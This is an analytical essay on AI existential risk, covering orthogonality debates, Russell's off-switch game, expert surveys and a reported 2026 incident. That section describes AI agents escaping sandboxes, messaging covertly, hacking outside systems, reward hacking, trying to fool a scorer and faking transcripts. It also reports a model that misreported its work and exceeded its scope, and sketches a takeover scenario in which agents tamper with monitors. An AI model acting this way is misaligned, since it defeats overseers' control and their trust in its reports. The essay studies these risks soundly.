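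Many others who warn about AI have left the industry, like Hinton, or warned from outside it, like Bostrom and Stephen Hawking. Another is Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who once worked at Microsoft Research and later wrote a book against the "cult of technology". In WEMU's *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity* (2026), he guesses that AI could already cause a disaster that harms tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and that one harming billions could be years or even months away. He doubts that AI could easily kill everyone. By contrast, Sara Hooker, who has worked with Google and co-founded an AI company, doesn't consider extinction a credible risk at all. So whether someone works in the industry is a poor guide to what they believe.

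This answers the charge of self-interest better than it answers Bender's objection. Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers, but he is still a computer scientist talking about the fate of societies. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Hooker raises a related problem about who gets to decide. When a few large companies agree that AI should slow down, they also claim the right to set the pace for everyone else, and smaller developers may lose access. A legislature could make that decision instead, after hearing from epidemiologists, grid engineers and workers as well as the companies.

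## The case for concern that does not depend on a singularity

Coxon and Hubinger fear AI that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Many researchers would still be worried if AI improved slowly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will probably exceed people in most fields at some point.
2. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that the goals of such systems match what people want.
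3. A capable system with the wrong goals has a reason to resist correction.
4. If it exceeds people in most fields, it may resist successfully.

People could therefore lose control of AI permanently. The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and it would still hold if such systems took fifty years to arrive. But a slow arrival would give researchers more time to learn how to shape an AI's goals, so someone who doubts that an explosion will happen can reasonably be less alarmed.

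### Turing, Wiener and Russell

In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, though he gave no date. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, traces the first step of the modern argument to this passage.

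In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines can act much faster than people, so it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone notices a mistake. People therefore have to be sure that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. A machine that learned strategy from war games, for example, might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

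The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Russell also explains why a machine might resist correction. A robot sent to fetch coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to stay switched on even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Staying switched on, acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities help with almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis holds that capable systems will therefore tend to pursue them.

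Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. He, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed the idea in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to its owner is *U*, and the robot doesn't know *U*. Acting has an expected value of E[*U*], and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot proposes the action and lets the owner stop it, the expected value is

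E[max(*U*, 0)]

because the owner blocks the action whenever *U* is negative. This is never lower than the value of either alternative. If the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that *U* is 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is −10, acting is worth 2 and letting the owner decide is worth 6.

The robot's willingness to defer depends on its uncertainty. If it becomes certain that *U* is 10, and the owner wrongly stops good actions a tenth of the time, deferring is worth only 9 on average, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. Russell's remedy therefore works only if machines remain uncertain as they learn more about people, and nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a modern language model.

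More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026. It finds that current systems lack the abilities they would need to escape human control permanently, but that they are improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also reports that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

### Can any intelligence have any goal?

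According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, a superintelligence would not necessarily be wise enough to have good goals, and could devote itself to counting grains of sand or making paperclips.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. As they reconstruct it, the argument has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis). They think each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, including thinking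 about whether their goals are good. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal. If the two premises concern different abilities, the conclusion doesn't follow. The objection applies equally to a superintelligence that takes a century to arrive.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved program for the board game Go. According to the risk argument, the program could realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to allow the first three realisations and rule out the last. Existing game programs are harmless partly because they can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous,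 a program would have to consider the wider situation, and people use the same ability to question their goals.

Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but asks what standard it would use to judge them. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would judge a new goal by whether adopting it would lead to more paperclips. Usually it would not, so the machine would keep its old goal. He allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI offering to build and protect an enormous heap of paperclips if the machine adopted nature conservation as its goal. The machine would agree because the deal would lead to more paperclips.

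He also replies to the Go example, arguing that the program could consider the thought that killing people is bad without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes a system less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins" to the program, then the claim that killing people is bad in itself is false in the program's terms.

This reply fails if there is an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and feel compelled to follow. Philosophers dispute whether an objective morality exists, whether every intelligent being could discover it, and whether knowing it would be enough to motivate action. Häggström doubts that all three hold, but admits that his reply is somewhat circular because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. Even an objective morality might not protect people. If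 it required maximizing pleasure, for instance, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

He concludes that the possibility of a benevolent outcome lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 percent chance that every superintelligence would discover a morality that protects people, and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if that isn't the case. The overall risk is then 14 percent.

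Häggström has the stronger argument in this exchange. Müller and Cannon show that a superintelligence might question its goals, but the risk argument fails only if this questioning reliably leads to goals that are good for people. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they may be wrong and that the stakes justify more research. They also think that instrumental AI could do very significant damage without being superintelligent.

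But Häggström's argument assumes a machine with a single, clearly defined goal, which language models don't have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that writers on AI risk sometimes move from the claim that a superintelligence could have hostile goals to the claim that it probably would. Developers train models on human writing and reward the behaviour they want, rather than choosing goals at random, so the danger depends on what this training produces.

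### The claim that everyone would die

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that training would almost certainly give a superintelligence the wrong goals. They claim that one built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, but they don't claim to know when.

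Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make modern AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into a program, and many different sets of internal drives could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that taste sweet but supply almost no energy. A superintelligence might similarly satisfy its drives in ways its developers never intended. They argue that it could kill people without hating them, by using the resources they need to live, and that people couldn't learn from the first failure because nobody would survive it.

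The comparison with evolution is weakened by the fact that developers can test a model, find a fault and train it again, while evolution can't inspect an animal's brain or plan ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can do this only while the system is too weak to escape, and that it may behave differently once it is strong enough. That possibility is a good reason to distrust reassuring tests, but it doesn't show that all attempts at correction will fail.

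To be nearly certain that a superintelligence will kill everyone, one must be nearly certain of every step in the argument. Suppose there are four steps: the system's goals turn out badly wrong, the developers fail to correct them, the system escapes control, and it then kills everyone. If each step has a 90 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the result is about 6 percent. Even a 6 percent chance would justify a great effort to prevent that outcome, though someone who accepts that figure thinks it is unlikely.

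### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also got into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and no person had told them to do any of this.

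OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to send one another over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part in the attack, but more than half of those that used the message board did.

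The agents were trying to pass their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had found them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer that would help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

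This is close to what Wiener feared. OpenAI wanted to measure skill and used a score as a stand-in, and the agents pursued the score in ways nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model involved had rewarded complex cheating, and that such cheating had become more common during the run.

Other parts of the agents' behaviour fit the theory less well. Russell's coffee argument implies that agents will try to keep running, but some of these agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Häggström expects a superintelligence to change its goals rarely, but these agents easily picked up goals from one another. One agent decided that it shouldn't harm real systems, but carried on when another agent told it to go ahead.

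Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. Others noted that it was probably unauthorised and joined it anyway. Müller and Cannon had asked whether an AI could have moral insight without the motivation to act on it. It is debatable whether a language model's written reasoning counts as moral insight, but the model can evidently reach the right verdict and then act against it.

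The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined contained small fakes. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were mostly trying to deceive the scorer. But a human investigator might read the same transcripts, so a successful method of faking them would mislead people too.

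The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes, and studied little outside the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the report.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported other cases, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

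In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also become less likely to leave work unfinished. Companies want agents that keep going when they meet an obstacle, but sometimes the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within the permitted scope.

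Like OpenAI's pauses in training, the decision shows that a leading company can hold back. But it is still unclear why the model got worse, and OpenAI said it would investigate.

### Bad machines or bad engineering

Several critics think the July incident was mainly a failure by OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at the company, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that "very basic engineering practices and accountability" could have prevented it. She thinks talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its products look powerful.

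The law professor Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, makes a similar case. She grants that researchers who had warned of such incidents were partly vindicated, but thinks the evidence shows an ordinary firm that cut corners. She cites the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. She worries that fear of rogue machines leads politicians to propose emergency off switches when they should require incident reports, independent audits and compensation for harm to outsiders. She notes that most AI rules don't cover systems that companies use only internally, which is where this incident began.

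The detailed reports that appeared after Klonick published her article in July support much of what she wrote. OpenAI hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. In later tests, those safeguards could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise computer infrastructure. The company also says its monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May.

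Weak security explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. An ordinary program in a badly built sandbox doesn't look for credentials or recruit other programs to help it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. The engineering critique and the argument from mismatched goals are therefore compatible, and both support the audits and reporting rules that Klonick wants. Their implications for the future differ. Better engineering should solve the problem if it is carelessness, but if more capable systems keep finding new ways around their restrictions, engineers will have to keep improving those restrictions at least as fast.

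Carelessness may also be hard to correct. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, says that models use any available means to reach their goals unless developers train them not to, and that competition gives companies little reason to adopt controls unless their rivals do too.

### What the incidents leave open about extinction

Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, writes in her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. In the scenario she imagines, agents hide inside an AI company, tamper with the systems meant to detect them, and then bring newer, more capable models into the group. As the company hands more work to AI, the group gains control of it, and governments and armies that depend on its systems become vulnerable.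 She thinks the best agents will probably be able to set up such a hidden operation by about the end of February 2027.

Cotra's estimate of how far AI has come is an impression, since nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. Most of the steps in her scenario also go further than anything the agents did. They made little effort to hide from people, and OpenAI began shutting them down on the day it noticed them in its own systems. But it noticed them only on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, and Cotra points out that future agents could be much more secretive.

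One reader of her essay doubts that "rogue agency" is the right description, because the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task. The distinction affects how developers should fix the problem but offers little reassurance about the risk. The argument from mismatched goals requires no rebellion, only that a system pursue some goal by means people would forbid and that people be unable to stop it.

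The incidents are good evidence that agents will sometimes pursue a goal in this way. They also show that companies can lose control of an agent for days. But people stopped the agents, which were far from exceeding people in most fields. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether people could regain control of a superintelligence, or whether losing control of one would lead to extinction.

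### What the experts expect

In survey results that the research group AI Impacts published in September 2026, AI researchers put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2042 at 50%. They answered in 2024, so their forecasts don't reflect the agents of 2026 or METR's findings at Anthropic. The corresponding year was 2047 in the group's 2023 survey and around 2060 in its 2022 survey.

Small changes in a question can greatly alter such results. The 2047 figure was for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the same survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2116. Respondents may also be unusually interested in AGI, as with the surveys Bostrom used.

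The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about AGI in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050. Combining the two medians gives about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, so the year of even odds must be later. The institute also says that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

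At least one forecast of human-level AI has not moved later over time, contrary to what critics of such forecasts suggest. Müller and Cannon mention an earlier survey, published by Müller and Bostrom in 2016, that put the date for even odds of human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. The new figure of 2042 falls within that range.

How dangerous human-level AI would be is a separate question from when it will arrive. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave advanced AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. Häggström's estimate for the next hundred years is also around 10 percent. These numbers are personal judgements about an event with no precedent, but they show that the concern is common among researchers in the field and not confined to a few activists.

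### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. A note defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

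Over 700 people had signed the open letter when it appeared, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later counted more than 50,000 signatories and described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The list also includes Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry also signed.

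The institute released a poll of Americans with the statement. According to a commenter on plex's (2025) announcement, *Statement on Superintelligence*, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute was also behind the campaign, and respondents may have had little idea what such a ban would involve.

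The statement doesn't mention an intelligence explosion or a singularity. Its only reference to timing is that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade, and signatories don't have to think that goal is realistic. The accompanying note lists many possible harms besides extinction, including economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity. A trade unionist could sign it because of jobs, and a religious leader because of human dignity. Someone who thinks companies will never succeed could still object to their trying, or want the public to have a say first.

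Scepticism about the singularity can also be a reason not to sign a letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies, and a prohibition is a drastic policy. A critic who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy might also worry that a famous letter against it makes it seem more real.

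Signatories may disagree about what they have asked for. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how to measure public support. Developers also can't be sure before training a system whether it will outperform everyone at nearly everything. An effective ban would therefore have to stop some training runs well below that level, which might prevent some useful systems as well as dangerous ones. The signatories would still have to agree on where to set the limit.
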